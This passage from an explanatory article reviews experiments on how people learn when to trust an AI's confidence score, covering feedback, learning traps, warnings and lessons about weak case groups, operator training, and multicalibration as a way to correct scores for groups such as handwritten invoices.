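| No feedback, participant sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from one experiment that randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, so a difference between samples is unlikely to explain why track record mattered only with feedback. Another group in that experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer, which is closer to how many AI tools present their output. Fewer students followed the hints, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a model that had been right and 6% followed one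 from a model that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

Even with feedback, participants learned less than they could have. After four confident errors in a row, the ideal observer would have odds of 256 to 1 that the AI was 60% accurate rather than 90%. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can choose the other answer. Yet 61% of unsure participants switched to the answer of a model that had been wrong every time. In a survey after the last conversation, participants in this group rated how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

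Participants without feedback could partly tell true claims from false ones. During the first four conversations of the experiment with random assignment, the model persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But rejecting individual false claims did not make them trust the model less on the last question. Similarly, a clerk might doubt one confident answer about a handwritten invoice without becoming warier of the next. The comparison to the clerk is an inference, because the models in the experiment showed no confidence score and were not better on some kinds of question than on others.

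In earlier experiments, people who got no feedback may have judged advisers partly by how often the advisers agreed with them. This design also removed that clue. Participants had been wrong on half of the first four questions and the model agreed with them on half, so agreement did not indicate how accurate the model was.

A user's own confidence can also be a poor substitute for feedback when the task is unfamiliar. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Participants who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Immediate feedback largely fixed this and improved accuracy. A user who checks an AI only against their own confident judgments could likewise reject right answers or accept wrong ones.

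The experiments with consistently wrong models also suggest that people start out trusting language models. In a fourth experiment, where the adviser was either a language model or another person, participants who disagreed with a language model in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Trust then mostly stayed high or fell. If the ideal observer started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the displayed confidence, it would need about seven more outcomes. But the participants had only five short conversations, and the students were not paid for being right. People might learn more over months of use, or when errors have consequences for them.

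### Errors behind a high score

The ideal observer learned the outcomes of a random quarter of the cases, but people have the least reason to check high-confidence answers. If the clerk checks one in 20 of these answers and never learns whether the rest were correct, finding the group takes about 96 working days instead of 19, or 1,930 instead of 385. Checking many low-confidence answers in the meantime can't show that 90% is too high for handwritten invoices.

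The clerk's assumptions about unchecked answers also matter. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes evidence from Henriksson and colleagues that people may engage in "constructivist coding". When they don't see an outcome, they remember the case as though the outcome they expected had happened, which strengthens what they already believe.

Suppose the clerk checks a quarter of the high-confidence answers on handwritten invoices and counts the rest as right. The AI is wrong on 40% of all these answers, but the clerk finds errors in only 10% of them. The clerk's tally shows 90% accuracy, which matches the displayed confidence, and more experience would only make the clerk more certain of that figure. If the clerk checked only one answer in 20, the tally would show 98%.

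This result depends on the clerk counting every unchecked answer as fully right. If the clerk instead counted each one according to a current estimate, say 90% right and 10% wrong, the unchecked answers would leave that estimate unchanged and the checked answers would slowly pull it down towards 60%. The experiments on constructivist coding did not involve AI confidence, so we don't know how people count unchecked answers when they use a confidence score.

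Errors sometimes surface without a check, for example when a supplier complains about a wrong payment. But a rare unreliable group can be hard to spot from complaints too. Suppose 1% of 1,000 high-confidence invoices are handwritten, and the AI is 90% accurate on the typed ones. It would make about four errors on the 10 handwritten invoices and 99 on the 990 typed ones. If every error led to a complaint, nearly all the complaints would concern typed invoices, even though handwritten ones are four times as likely to go wrong. To notice that difference, the clerk would have to know how many invoices of each kind the AI had read.

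### Learning traps

People's own choices can also keep them from seeing evidence that would correct a mistake. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, describe a task used to study these traps. Participants played beekeepers who saw cartoon bees that varied in four features, each with two possible values, such as two or six legs and a striped or spotted body. A combination of two features marked the dangerous bees, which were a quarter of the total. Participants earned one point for harvesting honey from a friendly bee and lost three for harvesting from a dangerous one. They earned no points for avoiding a bee, and one group wasn't told whether the bees they avoided were dangerous.

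Fewer than a quarter of that group learned the two-feature rule. A common mistake was to rely on one feature. For example, someone stung by a striped bee with two legs might decide that all two-legged bees are dangerous and avoid them. Half of those bees are friendly, but the person never sees the outcomes that would show this. They earn 8 points for every 16 bees instead of a possible 12, but they are never stung, so the rule seems to work. Most participants in a comparison group, who saw the outcome whether or not they harvested, learned the full rule.

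In a 2015 experiment, Rich and Gureckis gave 101 people 64 bees to learn from and then tested them without feedback. Those who had seen outcomes only when they harvested chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had seen every outcome. Their choices also matched a one-feature rule on 83% of test trials, compared with 74% for the other group. So they seem to have learned a simpler rule, not just made more random errors.

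Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a version of ALCOVE, the model that stores cases and learns which features to attend to. The model fell into the trap when it received outcomes only for the bees it approached, but not when it received the same number of outcomes for randomly chosen bees, so the trap came from which outcomes were missing rather than how many. The model also largely avoided the trap when Rich and Gureckis turned off its attention learning. Consistent with this, in an experiment by Liu with 75 people, those who attended to features more selectively early on were more likely to fall into a trap.

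With an AI, a similar trap could make a user's distrust too broad. Suppose the invoice reader fails only on handwritten invoices in a foreign currency. After one expensive error, a clerk starts entering all handwritten invoices without consulting the AI, and never learns that it reads the ones in domestic currency well. If the clerk instead ran the AI on every handwritten invoice and checked its answers, they would soon see that it was reliable on those.

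In many uses of AI, though, users learn whether an answer was right only if they check it, so the feedback works the opposite way from the bee task. Users who trust the AI too little tend to find this out because they keep checking, but those who trust it too much can go on doing so because they never check. Both applications are inferences, since nobody in these experiments was using an AI.

Li and colleagues found that the trap was less common when most bees caused a loss. They repeated the task with 215 adults, and in the original version with feedback only after harvesting, 39% were using a one-feature rule at the final test. When harvesting from most bees lost a point and only a quarter of the bees earned three, the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times higher. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses made people more attentive. Another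 likely reason is that people using a one-feature rule now harvested from some dangerous bees, and the repeated stings gave them evidence that the rule was wrong. Relying on an AI that is usually right is more like the original version, because most choices turn out well.

Traps can also prevent people from noticing a change. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023), the combination of features that marked dangerous bees changed without warning after 64 trials. By then, 21 participants were using a one-feature rule that made them avoid all the bees whose status changed. None of them noticed the change, and 19 were still using the same rule at the end. Of those who had learned the full rule under the same feedback, 69% noticed. In a second experiment, leading participants to expect a change did not help. Similarly, a clerk who had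 stopped using an AI for handwritten invoices would probably not find out if an update fixed its trouble with handwriting.

In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), trapped learners watched a partner who used the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most did not, mainly because they had trouble working out the rule from the partner's choices. Similarly, a new clerk might see a colleague check some confident answers and accept others, but not realize that the choice depended on the handwriting.

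### When experience could be enough

Some unreliable groups should be easy to find. A clerk who suspects that the AI is unreliable on handwritten invoices, sees two of them a day and learns the correct answer for each needs only about five working days to check. The workers who used the simulated AI Marvin had similar conditions, with few features to consider and immediate feedback, and several learned which objects it got wrong.

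Clear-cut failures are even easier to find. If the AI gets every case in a group wrong while showing 90% confidence, each error the clerk sees multiplies the odds of a total failure by 10. Two outcomes are enough for a group the clerk already suspects, and four are enough with 200 candidates. Even if the group is 1% of cases and the clerk learns a quarter of the answers, the clerk needs about 160 working days to see four outcomes and find the group, instead of 1,070.

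A striking error can also make its cause easier to guess. A clerk who sees that the AI read a handwritten 7 as a 1 will probably suspect handwriting straight away. If this reduces the plausible groups from 200 to five, the ideal observer needs 15 outcomes instead of 27.

The bigger benefit of a suspicion is that the clerk can choose what to check. If handwritten invoices are 1% of high-confidence cases, checking one random high-confidence answer a day would take about 960 working days to produce ten handwritten outcomes. Checking every handwritten invoice as it arrives would take about 96 working days and only about ten checks. Random checks are still useful for finding problems nobody suspects, and in the bee simulation they were enough to prevent the trap.

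Users often know something about where an AI is likely to fail. A bookkeeper knows which invoices are hard to read, and a translator may know which languages have little written material for an AI to learn from. Such knowledge helps the ideal observer a great deal when it is right, and causes only a short delay otherwise. If the observer initially considers the correct group ten times less plausible, it needs only about seven more outcomes to find it.

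A wrong guess may do much more harm to a real user because it also determines what they check. Someone who expects errors in foreign-currency invoices may check those closely and never look at the handwritten ones.

Users who pool their outcomes can find an unreliable subgroup that one user would miss. If twenty clerks in the 1% case kept a shared record, they would collect outcomes for ten handwritten invoices in about 19 working days, as fast as one clerk would if a fifth of the invoices were handwritten. The record would have to include correct answers as well as errors, the confidence shown for each answer, and whether each invoice was handwritten.

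## What changes when people are told where confidence fails

Once someone has found a group of cases where an AI's confidence misleads, they can warn users about those cases or correct the score. Experiments on warnings help show what users don't learn from experience alone. If warned users make better decisions than unwarned users on the same cases, the unwarned users must have missed the pattern or failed to use it. If both groups do equally well, the unwarned users may have worked out the pattern themselves, or the warning may have been useless.

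Participants in the experiments below were told where an AI was less accurate, which is information about b (baseline trust). None were told that a confidence score was less informative for some cases, which would be information about w.

### A sentence about the group

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. On each task, a third had no AI, and a third saw a simulated AI's answers. The rest also saw a sentence about the AI's accuracy whenever a case came from one of two groups where the AI often failed. For fake reviews, one group was reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

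Each worker judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in the first weak group and 1 of 5 in the second. Cabrera and colleagues do not mention any feedback after individual cases, so workers without the descriptions could find the weak groups only by comparing the AI's answers with their own judgment.

On reviews, workers who saw the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI (95% interval 6 to 22), and on birds they were about 8 points more accurate (0 to 16). But they were not reliably more accurate overall than workers who saw only the AI's answers, the comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions. On satellite images, overall accuracy did not differ reliably between any conditions, probably because people were already right about 90% of the time without help.

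The descriptions helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI kept confusing. People could tell them apart on their own, but did worse when they saw the AI's answers. The descriptions prevented this drop. They had no reliable effect on two species of wren, the other weak group.

For reviews, the descriptions did not reliably improve accuracy in either group where the AI was weak, although they could have. There were only two possible answers, so a worker who reversed the AI's answer in both groups would have been right on 7 of those 10 cases. By following the AI everywhere else, that worker would have been right on 26 of all 30 cases, or 87%. Workers' average accuracy stayed below the 73% they could have reached by always agreeing with the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that workers didn't know whether to override an answer they had reason to doubt.

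The descriptions did not change how much workers said they trusted the AI, but the question was about the AI as a whole. Someone who trusted it less on woodpeckers and more on other birds might give the same rating as before.

### Lessons before use

When a warning appears beside each case, people don't have to recognise which group the case belongs to or remember how accurate the AI is for that group. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead taught people rules before they started work.

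An algorithm found the rules by looking for groups of similar cases where people would do better by always using the AI's answer, or always ignoring it, than they already did. It therefore skipped groups where people already made the right choice. A language model then described each group in words, and the algorithm tested the description by searching for cases that it wrongly covered or left out. For example, the first description of a group of empty highways at night didn't mention the lack of traffic. After the language model was given counterexamples, it added that the highway was uncongested.

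In each lesson, participants judged a case, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and the rule. They also saw more examples and the accuracy of people and the AI in that group. Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks: finding traffic lights in blurred road images, and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, now an old model. The percentages of correct answers were:

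| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| After lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After lessons, with the rule shown beside each case | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| No lessons, with the rule shown beside each case | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| After practice with feedback, but no descriptions | 80.4 | not tested |

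On traffic lights, the lessons improved accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without lessons (p = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons). But the same trained people did not reliably beat the untaught group when the rules were on screen. Practice with feedback but no descriptions led to 80.4% accuracy, 2.2 points below the full lessons, a gap that could easily be due to chance. That practice also used groups found by a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

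It is also unclear what participants learned. One description covered city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which rules out very little. The AI displayed a confidence score with any traffic light it found, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the lessons changed how people used that score.

On exam questions, the lessons made no detectable difference. The standard errors are compatible with effects from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. One likely reason is that the comparison group already knew a good deal, because everyone received a card listing the AI's accuracy by category, such as 43% for machine learning and 86% for psychology and sociology. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants and often expressed uncertainty in its explanations.

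The card for traffic lights was less useful. It listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, but the participants' task was to work out whether there were any. Mozannar and colleagues describe feedback only in the practice and teaching stages, so the untaught group probably had little chance to learn from the AI's errors. The gain from the lessons therefore doesn't show what people without lessons would still miss after long experience with feedback.

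An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer to measuring what people miss. Participants saw examples from groups where a simulated AI did especially well or badly, and had to describe the groups themselves. Even with the examples picked out for them, only half described the groups accurately. Those participants later performed significantly better than the rest.

More recent studies with language models have had mixed results. Stringham and colleagues found in 2025 that teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its errors but did not improve the joint accuracy of people and AI. This is unsurprising if most of a model's errors fall outside the weak skills that a lesson could cover, as they do with GPT-4o.

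### Training operators

*Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) studied similar training for air traffic controllers two decades before these experiments. In a simulator, controllers used an automated tool to help them find aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. One group received a short briefing about this weakness.

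The briefed controllers trusted the tool less in the situations where it was weaker, as intended, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more conflicts, both real and false, so the briefing seems to have made them readier to raise an alarm without making them better at telling the two apart. They also said they were generally more likely to accept the tool's judgments without question, which Masalonis considered mostly appropriate because the tool was usually right.

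A later experiment suggests that such training matters most when people are busy. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, had 16 novices reroute simulated aircraft around bad weather. Half of them learned how an automated adviser produced its recommendations and when to trust them. The two groups performed similarly when they had time to examine the alternatives, but the trained group did better under a heavy workload. Each group had only eight people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds for confidence scores, knowing where a score fails would help most when users can't check every answer.

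A general warning may achieve less than a specific one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had seen misses were less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer problems. But the benefit was limited to the kind of failure they had seen. They were no more careful with the system's diagnoses than the others, and followed wrong ones as often.

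### Planted failures

The closest test of learning a combination of cues comes from an American defence research programme on explainable AI. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), people played a small battle in the video game StarCraft 2 and could hand some of the work to an AI. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the attack waves. For example, it stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines.

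This rule is a cue interaction, like Marvin's failure on small circles. Players could see the AI fail, but they had to connect its behaviour with a detail as unlikely as an odd number of marines.

Druce and colleagues measured how well people played alone, with the AI, and with the AI after studying explanations of its actions. The explanations accompanied a replay and identified the conditions that had led to each action. After studying them, players understood the AI better and scored higher. They found no evidence that either improved significantly without explanations. Some players moved their own units to draw enemies out of the quadrant where the AI would fail.

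The experiment suggests that people can use a cue interaction they probably would not have discovered alone. The size and exact source of the benefit are uncertain, however, because the article reports no sample size or test statistics, and players had an experimenter-led tutorial as well as explanations. The rules were also stranger than most real failures. Some players rejected correct explanations because a human would never fail that way, and users might object to explanations of a real AI's odd weaknesses for the same reason.

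### Showing type and score together

Remembering a rule and applying it to each case takes effort, which a better display might reduce. In laboratory learning experiments, people sometimes used a combination of cues more when the cues formed a single object. A designer could draw the confidence score as a solid bar for typed invoices and a hatched bar for handwritten ones. These experiments suggest that users would then learn more easily that a long hatched bar is less reliable than a long solid one.

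None of the experiments above tested this prediction about AI displays. Cabrera and colleagues came closest by putting a sentence about the group beside the AI's answer, but they showed no confidence score and did not compare layouts. The benefit might also depend on the AI system, since Edgell and Morrissey found it in only one of their two environments.

A fair test would need a third display, with an ordinary bar and a separate hatched mark beside it, to check whether the hatched bar helps only by drawing attention to handwriting. All three groups would need feedback, because the prediction is about how quickly people learn what the bars mean.

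### Correcting the score

A developer could also remove the interaction, so that users don't have to learn it. For example, where the invoice reader now shows 90%, it could show 97.5% for typed invoices and 60% for handwritten ones, to match its accuracy on each. If every score were corrected in this way, users could take the score at face value for both types.

Multicalibration extends this to a whole list of groups, which may overlap. The algorithm proposed by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues looks for a group and score level where the average score is too far from the true rate, shifts those scores, and repeats. A correction for handwritten invoices could upset the scores for foreign-currency ones, but the process can't go on forever. Moving the scores in one cell to that cell's true accuracy reduces the mean squared error by

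share of cases in the cell × (size of the correction)²

This error starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below 0, so only a limited number of corrections of a given size are possible. If each correction moves at least 1% of cases by at least 10 points, there can be at most 10,000 corrections, and normally far fewer.

The corrected scores, unlike the original score, would be right for any office's mix of typed and handwritten invoices, as long as accuracy within each type stayed the same. They would be wrong if the handwriting became harder to read, for example. Like any calibrated score, they might still not show which handwritten invoices to check first.

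Correcting a score takes more data than noticing that it is wrong. An ideal observer needs about ten outcomes to conclude that 90% is too high for handwritten invoices. Estimating the true figure to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 outcomes from handwritten invoices with that score. If handwritten invoices are 1% of the cases with that score, a developer who checks those cases at random needs about 37,000 outcomes. The system must also recognise handwriting in each new invoice to apply the right correction.

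The correction could also confuse experienced users. A clerk who has learned to read 90% as 60% on handwritten invoices has lowered b by about 1.8. If the clerk keeps making this adjustment after the system starts showing 60%, they will expect only 20% of these answers to be right. Users therefore need to know that the score has changed.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, propose changing the AI itself, so that it does better on the answers people are likely to accept. They assume that users take its confidence at face value and accept an answer when

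confidence ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

where a is the user's own accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task by hand and β is the penalty for a mistake. If users are always right but doing the task costs half a point and a mistake costs one, they should accept answers with at least 75% confidence. The researchers trained models to maximise the expected payoff from this behaviour. However, the payoff from actual right and wrong answers fell on all four real datasets they tried. Their method also averages over all cases, so it could improve the total while leaving a small group badly served.

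### Adjusting to the user's own confidence

A developer can use the same kind of correction when the meaning of an AI's score depends on how confident the user is. Suppose an AI in the card game of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez gives a 70% chance that a card is red. The true figure might be 60% when the player feels sure of red and 80% when the player doubts it. If the two situations are equally common, the AI is calibrated on average but wrong in both. The developer would treat each level of the player's confidence as a group on the list and replace 70% with 60% or 80% accordingly.

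If the corrections are exact, the player can follow the AI's probability at every level of their own confidence. Human alignment is the weaker condition that the outcome becomes more likely as either the person's or the AI's confidence rises. It guarantees only that simple cut-offs are enough, so the person still has to learn where to set them.

These data are harder to collect than data on invoice types, because users must state their confidence before they see the AI's. Five levels of user confidence and ten of AI confidence give 50 combinations, and estimating each to within 5 percentage points could take more than 18,000 outcomes in total. The system would also have to ask users for their confidence on every new case. Corrections based on many people's answers might not suit a particular user, who could mean something different by "fairly sure".

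### Groups nobody has listed

Both kinds of correction can miss a group that nobody has listed, though they can still help by accident if that group overlaps with a listed one. Suppose nobody has thought of handwriting, but the developer corrects the invoice reader's scores for the clerk's confidence. Among invoices marked 90%, the clerk feels unsure about 80% of the handwritten ones and 20% of the typed ones. If accuracy otherwise depends only on handwriting, the corrected score is about 79% when the clerk is unsure and 95% when the clerk is sure. Handwritten invoices then score 82% on average instead of 90%, but their accuracy is still 60%. If the clerk were equally confident about both types, the correction would not help.

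Warnings and lessons both require someone to know the AI's weaknesses. Cabrera and colleagues and Druce and colleagues knew them because they had planted them. In a real AI, the weaknesses have to be found first, and Stringham and colleagues report that automatic methods for finding them had mixed success even with failure patterns already known to exist.

An incomplete list of the AI's weak groups could also lead people to accept more wrong answers in the groups it omits. Masalonis's briefed controllers became more willing to accept the tool's judgments in general, and Cabrera and colleagues think that their descriptions made workers rely more on the AI elsewhere, although that difference was not statistically reliable. If a warning about foreign-currency invoices makes a clerk trust the AI more on all other invoices, the clerk may accept even more wrong answers on handwritten domestic ones.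 This is an inference, since neither experiment included a weak group missing from the list. A developer who issues such a warning could reduce the risk by continuing to check a random sample of the cases it does not mention.
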